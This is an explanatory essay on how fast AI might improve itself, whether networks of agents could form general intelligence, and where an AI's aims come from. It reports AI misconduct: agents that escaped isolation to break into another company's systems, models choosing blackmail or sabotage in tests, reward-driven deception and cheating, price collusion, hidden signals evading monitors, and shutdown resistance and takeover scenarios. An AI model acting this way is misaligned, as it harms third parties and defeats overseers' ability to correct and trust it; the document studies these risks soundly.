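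In August, for example, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which the public version omitted, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

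### What a doubling implies about the loop

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, and compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve about two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, so Cotra arrives at roughly ten times, close to the staff's estimate of 12.

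Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, instead used data from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that, on standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree.

Cotra's assumption also makes an explosion driven by software alone harder to reach. When labour and experiments matter equally, Whitfill and Wu's equation requires r to be above 2, and all three central estimates in Chan and colleagues fall below that. So even if AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, as Cotra suspects, the loop could still fade if compute stopped growing. Keeping it going would take continued investment in chips or better ways to extrapolate from small experiments.

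Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the evidence about the loop from the evidence about dates. Tom Davidson, who also worked on the paper by Chan and colleagues, thinks METR's findings are a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. They are a weaker reason to expect progress to accelerate afterwards. That depends on a chain with three stages:

1. More capable models supply more research labour.
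2. More labour produces more total research effort, even if compute for experiments is limited.
3. More research effort produces more capable models.

The evidence for the first stage became much stronger. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the index, and research labour grew far more than Davidson had expected from such a gain. The evidence for the third stage also looks a little stronger, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from AI being easier to improve than people thought. If AI labour explains less of the speed-up, easier progress must explain more of it, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly.

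Davidson changed his mind least about the second stage. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. It is also evidence against a σ of zero, provided that compute for experiments did not grow faster either. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, whereas a software-only explosion has to continue on a fixed supply. The doubling also doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way". That seems right, since the evidence is one company's record over one year, mostly on tasks with clear answers.

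### Which risks depend on the loop

Chan and colleagues name three dangers of an intelligence explosion, and each of them needs a different part of the loop.

The risk of having too little time to adapt depends on how fast AI improves. AI could help to design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture, distribute and administer the vaccine. Such mismatches matter more when progress is faster. In purely digital fields, defences may speed up as much as attacks. AI that improves AI would leave too little time to adapt, but so would any other source of sudden progress, including the single insight that Byrnes expects.

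Loss of oversight inside laboratories depends on research being automated, but it would be a danger even if r were below 1. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system that does the research could also shape its successors to share its aims. Chan and colleagues cite an incident from 2026 in which about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, each meant to work in isolation on a security test, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. This happened without an intelligence explosion. Slower progress would give people more time to fix such failures, but it would not restore their role in the research.

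The danger that one actor pulls far ahead depends most directly on r. Suppose two companies follow the path for r = 1.4 in the earlier table, three months apart. Three months after the leader starts, its software is about 1.5 times as good as its rival's. After 15 months it is nearly five times as good, and after 18 months, just before the equation breaks down, about 90 times. At r = 0.8 the gap narrows from 1.6 times to 1.4 times over the same period. Even with a high r, the leader wins only if rivals can't copy its work the way Google's rivals copied the transformer. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI can keep its work secret more easily than in 2017, because it can use its best models internally without releasing them.

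Many other arguments about catastrophe don't depend on the loop. A criminal can misuse an ordinary model. Even if progress is steady, systems that pursue measurable targets can slowly displace what people want, as in the first half of Christiano's scenario. A model that comes out of pretraining and reinforcement learning with the wrong aims may be dangerous even if it never does AI research. The loop makes all of these risks more urgent, which is one reason arguments about them often include it.

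Christiano's position shows how much the assumption can change a forecast. In 2018 he argued for a slow takeoff. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. He had never ruled out a fast takeoff, so this is a change of degree.

### "AI 2027", one ingredient at a time

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is hard to classify because it uses all four routes. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, through a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. The table lists the main steps to superintelligence.

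| Step in the scenario | Main ingredient | The story without it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and trains models that are good at coding | Scale | No model is good enough at research to start the loop |
| About 200,000 copies of Agent-3 write code and run experiments in parallel | Agents | Models give advice, but people still carry out the work, at a human pace |
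| Models begin to reason in internal numbers instead of words, and to learn from their own long deliberations | New insights | Agent-3 comes later or is weaker, and people can still read its reasoning |
| Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week and designs Agent-5 | The loop | Superintelligence takes many more years, and rivals and governments have time to react |

Scale comes first and matters throughout, because the automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. The scenario describes OpenBrain as short of compute when it is progressing fastest. If σ is close to zero, the later steps stall even if every earlier step went as planned. Deploying a skilled model as agents turns it into a workforce. It also makes Agent-4's eventual disloyalty dangerous, because its copies run most of the company's research.

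The new insights make the models more capable, but they also move the models' reasoning out of readable text, which removes the main way of noticing that Agent-4 has aims of its own. The scenario has two endings, and in the less disastrous one OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in plain English, so the scenario itself shows what changes when the reasoning is readable again. However, copies of Agent-2 help to find the insights, so a weaker loop would probably delay them as well.

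Removing the loop has the largest effect on the dates, and there are two ways to do it. If AI never automates research, the step from Agent-3 to superintelligence needs more human work than any company could supply within decades. If AI does automate research but r is below 1, OpenBrain gets a burst of progress from its new workforce that then fades. Davidson notes that even then, progress would be much faster than today's. The story might take several years instead of several months, long enough for a rival to catch up or for a government to intervene more than once.

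Agent-4's misalignment comes from an assumption about training, not from any of the four ingredients. Both endings share the same development model until a committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and Agent-4's successors kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, a very small group of people keeps control.

Events have so far moved faster than the *AI 2027* scenario on one measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), several of whom wrote the scenario, calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

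These forecasts share the weaknesses of METR's estimate. If the true speed-up were 1.3, which would not surprise METR, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues' own model also did badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given a speed-up of 1.7 by November less than a 4% chance. They offer several possible explanations but do not firmly conclude which is right. Because the model missed the start of the acceleration by so much, it may be equally wrong about how long the acceleration lasts.

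## Scaffolding and groups of agents as the route to general intelligence

In *AI 2027*, about 200,000 copies of one model do most of a company's research. If a group of agents can do things that none of them can do alone, developers might reach general intelligence without training a generally intelligent model. General capability would come from the scaffolding around the models, including how the agents divide up the work.

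The claim that scaffolding is the source of general intelligence is stronger than the claim that scaffolding is useful. It requires the whole system to be able to do things that the model can't do even with ordinary tools. Tools often only let a model use abilities it already had, just as a phone helps a manager run a company but doesn't supply the manager's judgement.

The claim covers three different arrangements. In the simplest, a single model works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program, sees the result and chooses its next action, and it may keep notes in a file. In an orchestrated team, one company runs many agents, often copies of the same model, and a lead agent may divide up the work and collect the results. In an open network, agents with different owners find one another and trade services. A company can shut down its own loop or team, but nobody can shut down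 an open network. Researchers have tested loops extensively and teams to some extent, while the case for open networks is still mostly theoretical.

### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treated general intelligence as a property of a whole range of services. People create AI systems through research and development, and these systems perform tasks for people, which Drexler called services. He argued that research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take those over too. New services then become quicker to build, until AI can provide nearly any service a client might want, including developing new services. Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In his 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, "comprehensive" corresponds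 to "general" in AGI.

If a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres, one service can interpret the request, another can ask about anything unclear, and others can propose designs, build the scheduler, test it and monitor it in use. None of them has to be good at everything, and the finished scheduler doesn't need to redesign itself. Broad knowledge also doesn't by itself give a system long-term plans. In Drexler's own example, an excellent translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but each job ends when the text is translated.

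Drexler accepted that someone could build a single, self-improving general agent, but argued that nobody needs one. Any technique that would let an agent improve itself could more easily improve the services that develop AI. Those services could pool the experience of every copy of a system in use, train an upgrade and test it before release. A self-improving agent would be harder to build and less predictable, and would offer clients nothing extra. He also argued that a collection of competing services would not amount to one agent with one goal, even if every service were rational.

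Drexler acknowledged "ample risks" in the report. Cheap, powerful services could help criminals, or help somebody build the dangerous agent that he thought unnecessary. He also left open what would keep a system of services from starting to behave like an agent. Competition might push people to give AI control of fast decisions in markets and battles. He thought they had less reason to hand over strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people can evaluate advice before acting on it.

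Language models turned out to be far more general than the specialised systems Drexler had expected. A single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. When Drexler reviewed his position four years later in a post, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he conceded that this generality "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a single general system would be too complicated. He also now thought general agents were easier to build than he had believed, and that developers would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument for preferring one powerful agent, since developers can train or prompt a general model to keep to a narrow role.

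If every service is the same general model in a different role, the generality comes from the model's training. CAIS has therefore held up better as advice about how to use advanced AI than as an explanation of where general intelligence comes from.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, revived the explanation in a different form. They work at Google DeepMind and argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. Their argument has five steps:

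1. Each model's abilities are uneven. It may reason at doctoral level on one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one.
2. Developers give agents different tools and scaffolds. A scaffold designed for one field often makes an agent worse at others, so agents specialise.
3. Buyers encourage this, because a cheap specialist is enough for most jobs.
4. Shared communication standards let agents find one another, pass on tasks and buy skills they lack.
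5. The network sends each task to the most suitable agent, or splits up a task that no agent can manage. Once it can do this across enough kinds of work, the network as a whole is generally intelligent.

The change could be gradual, or it could come suddenly when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think it could also happen without a central coordinator. They expect the pace to depend on how easily companies can replace human labour with agents. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network remains sparse, but if it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

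Their main example is a financial report. Agent A plans the work and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The group can produce an analysis that none of its members could produce alone.

However, each member needs the others mainly because it has only some of the tools. A single capable model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code might do all four parts. The example shows how a division of labour works, but not that it creates a new kind of ability.

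The economic argument has a similar gap. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best model became much cheaper, a specialised one might cost slightly less. They conclude that AGI would be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than a single entity. This explains well why such an economy might develop, but if the expensive model could do every job in it, that model would already be AGI, and the network would only be a cheaper way to do the work.

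For a patchwork of agents to reach general intelligence before any single model does, some of its members must have something that the best model lacks. That might be greater skill in a narrow field, but access to data and systems is a more lasting advantage. A hospital's agent can read patient records and a bank's agent can move money, while a better model at an AI company can do neither without permission. A network might therefore be able to act across a whole economy before any single system can, even if one model in it is the best at every task.

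### How anyone would know

A company can test a single model for general intelligence, but there may be no clear moment when a patchwork of agents reaches it. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. Another sign would be an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information.

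This test would be hard to apply because the tester has to know what each agent could do alone with good tools, and also has to see messages between companies that have commercial reasons to keep them private. Including people complicates the test further, because groups of people and machines already solve problems that no individual could. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this arguably makes the idea trivial. They would still count a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the goals and coordinated the work itself and hired people only for narrow tasks.

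### What scaffolding added in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offered an early estimate of how much can be gained after a model's initial training. They converted improvements into a "compute-equivalent gain":

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the original model and C′ is the compute developers would need to train an unimproved model to the same score as the improved one. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

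| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and search engine (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About the same |
| A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent that can split up tasks, keep a memory and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
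| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fivefold gain is equivalent to about eight months of progress and a twentyfold gain to about sixteen months. Each gain applies only to the tasks that the improvement helps with. A calculator, for example, doesn't make a model better at writing. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Several of the largest gains also required much more computation to run, so they came partly from that computation rather than from better organisation.

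### Recent tests of scaffolds and teams

By 2026, a simple scaffold gave a single agent most of the benefit of a more elaborate one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with coding products from Anthropic and OpenAI. The measure was how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Neither product did better than METR's default scaffolds with the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of METR's scaffolds was little more than a loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result.

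*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a similar result for two models. Changing the scaffold moved the share of tasks solved by at most eight percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But it changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Both studies compared one working scaffold with another, so they don't show that models would do well without tools. They suggest that a basic set of tools provides most of the benefit, and that later refinements mainly affect token use.

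Teams have more varied effects. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave each team the same total budget as a single agent, so that a team could not score higher merely by doing more work. Agents in the teams worked separately, reported to a coordinator, debated one another, or combined the last two methods. The table compares each team's average score with that of a single agent.

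| Task | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On financial analysis, the same kind of work as in the example from Tomašev and colleagues, a coordinated team scored 63% and a single agent scored 35%. The team did better because its members could look into different sources in parallel. The difference was still one of degree, since the single agent scored more than half as high as the team.

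In Minecraft, dividing the work among several agents made performance worse. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials and craft the wall in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory check and the crafting to separate agents, though only the crafting was real work. Because the budget was fixed, every message between agents left less of it for solving the problem.

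Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, teams of agents will add less on the same tasks as models improve. The evidence is limited, because the strongest model they tested was GPT-5, two of the six tests used only 20 problems each, and their equation explained less than half of the variation in results. Companies also use teams of agents specifically to spend more computation than one agent can, and the experiment deliberately removed that advantage.

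### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The best-known case of spending more is OpenAI's 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could exchange messages. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started.

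The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. By the rough conversion that Chan and colleagues use, this equals about a thousand years of one researcher's working time. Split evenly among 10,000 agents, the output is 13 million tokens each. One agent writing at the same speed would have needed about a century to produce it all. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

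Organising the agents as a group can therefore explain the speed and the pursuit of many approaches at once. It is much harder to tell whether the group could produce an idea that no single agent could. The model was new and, according to OpenAI, much more capable than its best public model, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version during the run. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours. Although that problem was different, the result suggests that the model could produce major results without thousands of agents.

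OpenAI's staff also did some of the organising. They moved agents over from other problems after the frictionless result, gave them that result, and used the company's coding tool Codex to pass the best insights between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents.

The general method came from people too. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw a way to break the equations using the outside force, a term that most experts leave out. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then pursued this approach, and OpenAI's solution used a similar one. Scientific American also reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of the pair's progress. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was released.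 On either account, human mathematicians had the basic idea before the agents began.

To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to repeat the run once with the same model and number of tokens but no messages between agents, and once with an older model and the same organisation of agents. OpenAI reports neither comparison. The result shows what a strong model can do with a large token budget and well-organised agents, but it does not show that organisation can turn a limited model into a general one.

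### Whether better models make scaffolds unnecessary

Developers often train the next model to do what a scaffold did for the last one. In the 2023 study, users had to request step-by-step reasoning in a prompt, but reasoning models now learn to do it in training. This fits the bitter lesson, which holds that hand-designed structure tends to perform worse than methods that use more computation. On this view, scaffolding gives developers an early look at abilities that the next model will have anyway.

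The objection is persuasive for planning loops and prompts, but less so for tools and access. A model can learn to use a database, but the data stays outside the model and keeps changing. Better models also make new scaffolds possible. Davidson and colleagues noted that many improvements work only once a model is large enough, and a team of 10,000 agents would achieve little if its members couldn't understand one another's work. Scaffolding may therefore keep adding to what each generation of models can do, though the gains depend on the model.

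A second objection is that copies of one model add speed more than diversity. Genewein and colleagues observe that human organisations gain both from parallel work and from members with different skills. In today's groups of agents, the specialists are often one general model with different prompts, and the gains often come from parallel work. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a group can be more than the sum of its parts.

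Agents that check each other's work catch more errors if they differ from one another. Suppose each of three agents misses 20% of the errors in a proof. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. If they are copies with identical blind spots, they will still miss 20%. However, Tomašev and colleagues expect copies to have fewer conflicting aims and to coordinate more easily. An open network of different models might be better at catching mistakes, but it would be harder to keep the network working towards one goal.

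Speed alone can still be dangerous. If a team completes a century of work in four days, people have very little time to respond, even if a single agent would eventually have reached the same result. The objection therefore weakens the claim that organisation creates general intelligence much more than the risk arguments about large groups of agents.

### Risks that come from the system around the model

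If capability depends on the surrounding system, a test of the model alone can miss it. The recent coding comparisons are fairly reassuring about single agents, since a simple scaffold seems to bring out most of what they can do. The gap between one agent and an expensive team is more worrying, because a safety test that runs one agent for a few hours would not show what 10,000 of them can achieve for several million dollars.

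Capability can also rise after a model's release. Davidson and colleagues found that extra training to add an ability typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute they put at about $50 million, those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Many more people can afford that than can train a leading model, so they proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. The buffer has to be larger if outsiders can combine several improvements, and nobody knew how large the combined gain might be.

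In an open network, responsibility is spread over many parties. Suppose the four agents in the financial example belong to four companies. Agent B retrieves a forged filing, Agent C copies its figures correctly, Agent D analyses them correctly, and a pension fund loses money by relying on Agent A's summary. Each company can say that its agent did what it was asked. Tomašev and colleagues think the law could treat a group of agents as it treats a corporation, which is liable as a single entity. But a corporation has a registered name and assets, while a group of agents might exist only for one afternoon. Their proposed safeguards, which have four layers ranging from market rules to regulation, would therefore tie every agent to a legal owner.

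Finally, agents that pass every individual test may cause harm together. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) call this "agentic alignment drift" and cite experiments in which language models divided up markets without being told to. Sellers' agents may also keep prices high without communicating, if each learns that rivals will match any price cut. Customers then pay more, although every agent is faithfully serving its owner.

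These experiments show that agents behaving well in isolation is not enough evidence that they will behave well as a group. They don't show that agents would jointly seize power, and high prices are not a catastrophe. The risk also extends beyond simulated markets, as shown by the incident with about 1,200 OpenAI agents that Chan and colleagues cite.

Groups may also be easier to supervise than single models in one respect. Tomašev and colleagues argue that regulators could watch and limit the exchanges between agents, whereas the reasoning inside one large model is opaque. This monitoring works best for a team whose owner records every message, and less well for an open network whose messages are spread across many companies. Pierucci and colleagues add that agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking text or prices. Even complete records would be too long for people to read. At one minute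 per message, one person would need more than twenty working years to read the Navier–Stokes run alone. Other AI systems would therefore have to do most of the reading, and they may have the same blind spots as the agents they are checking.

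## Where an AI's aims would come from under each route

People would have less need to supervise AI systems if they could count on those systems to have the aims their developers intended. The classic argument for expecting dangerous aims is older than language models. It has three premises:

1. A highly capable AI will be an agent with stable goals that it pursues over long periods.
2. Almost any such goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if someone switches the agent off. Agents with very different goals will therefore all tend to seek power and resist shutdown. This tendency is called instrumental convergence.
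3. High intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system need not be humane. This is the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom named the second and third premises in 2012. If all three hold, an AI whose goal doesn't account for people will compete with them for control, as Shah's utility maximizer does.

Instrumental convergence depends heavily on how far ahead an agent's goal extends. Suppose a system values every day of work on its task equally, and there is a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off for good tonight. Disabling the switch would take half a day's work. This would save 50 days of work on average if the system's goal covers the next thousand days, but would waste half a day if the goal covers only today's task. Instrumental convergence therefore holds on any route, but only for systems with long-range goals and no strong preference against such behaviour.

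The orthogonality thesis also holds on any route, but it establishes only that an intelligent system could be unkind, not that the systems people build will be. The risk argument therefore needs a development model, in Shah's sense, to show that training produces long-range goals and that those goals would be bad for people. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* makes this dependence explicit, arguing that disaster is likely by default if today's development methods lead directly to powerful enough systems and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

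### Text predictors and imitated characters

On the scale-and-data route, training starts with text prediction, which doesn't obviously produce an agent. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* describes three kinds of AI that theorists had in mind in the 2010s. An agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle only answers questions. In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that GPT models are none of these, and called them simulators.

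Pretraining adjusts a network only to predict text well. A good continuation of a villain's speech contains the villain's schemes, and a good continuation of a nurse's letter contains the nurse's worries. These characters have goals, but the network will continue the story just as readily if the villain loses. The first premise of the classic argument then applies to the characters, most of which disappear when the text ends. Their goals come from human writing, which covers a much narrower range of goals than the orthogonality thesis allows.

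Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this view to modern assistants. They propose that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the network can simulate. Part of their evidence is an effect called emergent misalignment. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks, the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the tasks had no obvious connection with either. A person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. Training on the same answers did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

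These experiments test aims that come from imitation. They can't show how a learner that had never read human text would generalise from the same examples, because it would have no malicious characters to imitate.

An AI can imitate bad aims, such as those of the murderous machines common in fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any training after pretraining had encouraged that goal. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

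It is less clear whether the Assistant's character fully explains what the system does. On one view, the network has no aims of its own and runs the character like an operating system. On the opposite view, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which a human in a text tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide the next request. If the coin lands heads, the human will ask a probability question, and if it lands tails, the human will ask for help poisoning a city's water. The text breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it.

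When completing a human's line about a coin toss, Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained network behind Claude usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected predictions outside its own lines. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest operating-system view, in which the network remains a neutral predictor, but it falls far short of showing that the network is an alien with plans. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter.

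Prediction might also create a kind of aim through feedback. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, the next model trains on those, and training reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation. Over many rounds, this could favour computations that make the world's text more like what they produce, although nobody rewarded influence. The mechanism is plausible but slow, because each round requires people to publish the text and a developer to train a new model.

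### Changing an imitator's character

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether better examples could change the character. They started with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option in 22% of cases on average.

Researchers suspected that Claude's safety training had too few examples of agents using tools, so in an unfamiliar setting the model would treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act as an AI in such a story would. Consistent with this, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

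| Extra training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples (30 million tokens) of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| The same kind of examples, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

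Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

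In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In tests with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted after later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

The study is good evidence that imitation is an important source of a language model's aims, and that developers can change those aims by changing the text the model is trained on. It is much weaker evidence about aims that come from reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating. The study also does not apply to a system that never learns behaviour from human text, because stories about kind machines would only teach such a system about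 stories, not how to behave.

### Reward for appearing well-behaved

Reinforcement learning gives the classic argument a different starting point, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In the best-known version of this argument, *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra imagines that a company trains one powerful network on a wide variety of hard tasks, from software development to writing novels, and uses human feedback to reward good work. She considered this the most straightforward way to build world-transforming AI with very little innovation in technique.

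Her argument then has four steps. To do well on such varied tasks, the network has to understand the world, including that it is an AI in training and that people are judging it. Those people make mistakes, so an answer that hides a failure sometimes scores better than one that admits it. Training therefore favours a system that does whatever earns a high score over one that is honest even when honesty lowers its score. Once such systems do much of the world's work and people can no longer check them, good behaviour stops being the best way for the systems to get what they want, and seizing control may become better.

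Even weak pressure towards deception can matter. Suppose that judges can be fooled in 20 of 1,000 tasks. An honest model and a model that aims only for a high score behave identically in the other 980, so a developer can't use those tasks to tell them apart. The remaining 20 reward the second model. Punishing the tricks that judges catch may teach the model to be honest, or it may teach the model to use only tricks that work.

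Cotra's conclusion depends on reward being strong enough to replace the character learned from text. Byrnes thought in 2025 that it was not yet that strong. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he gives a partly invented example of a model that has to produce a difficult proof. The chance of success is 10^−50 for an untrained network, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human approval and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, where each bit is a doubling of the chance. On this basis he attributes nearly all of a language model's competence to imitation.

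That doesn't settle where its aims come from, because eight bits are enough to pick one pattern of behaviour out of about 250. Reward could therefore determine which imitated character a model plays, even if it creates none of them. Similarly, Byrnes thinks training on human approval removed incoherent and grumpy behaviour but couldn't distinguish characters that stay nice from characters that are nice until they get an opportunity. Training on checkable results then selects for success by any means. He cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

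The balance has probably moved further towards reward since then, as reinforcement learning has grown. But Byrnes notes that much of its compute goes into generating attempts, and that it makes relatively few changes to the network. Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that characters did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded the later stages. This suggests that reward had not yet replaced imitation, but it doesn't show how much more reward would be needed to do so.

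### Whether trained systems have stable goals

Cotra's argument also needs a system that pursues its aim consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently aim at the wrong thing or because their behaviour is erratic. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

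Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The measure they call error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3 on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because longer answers to the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

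The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

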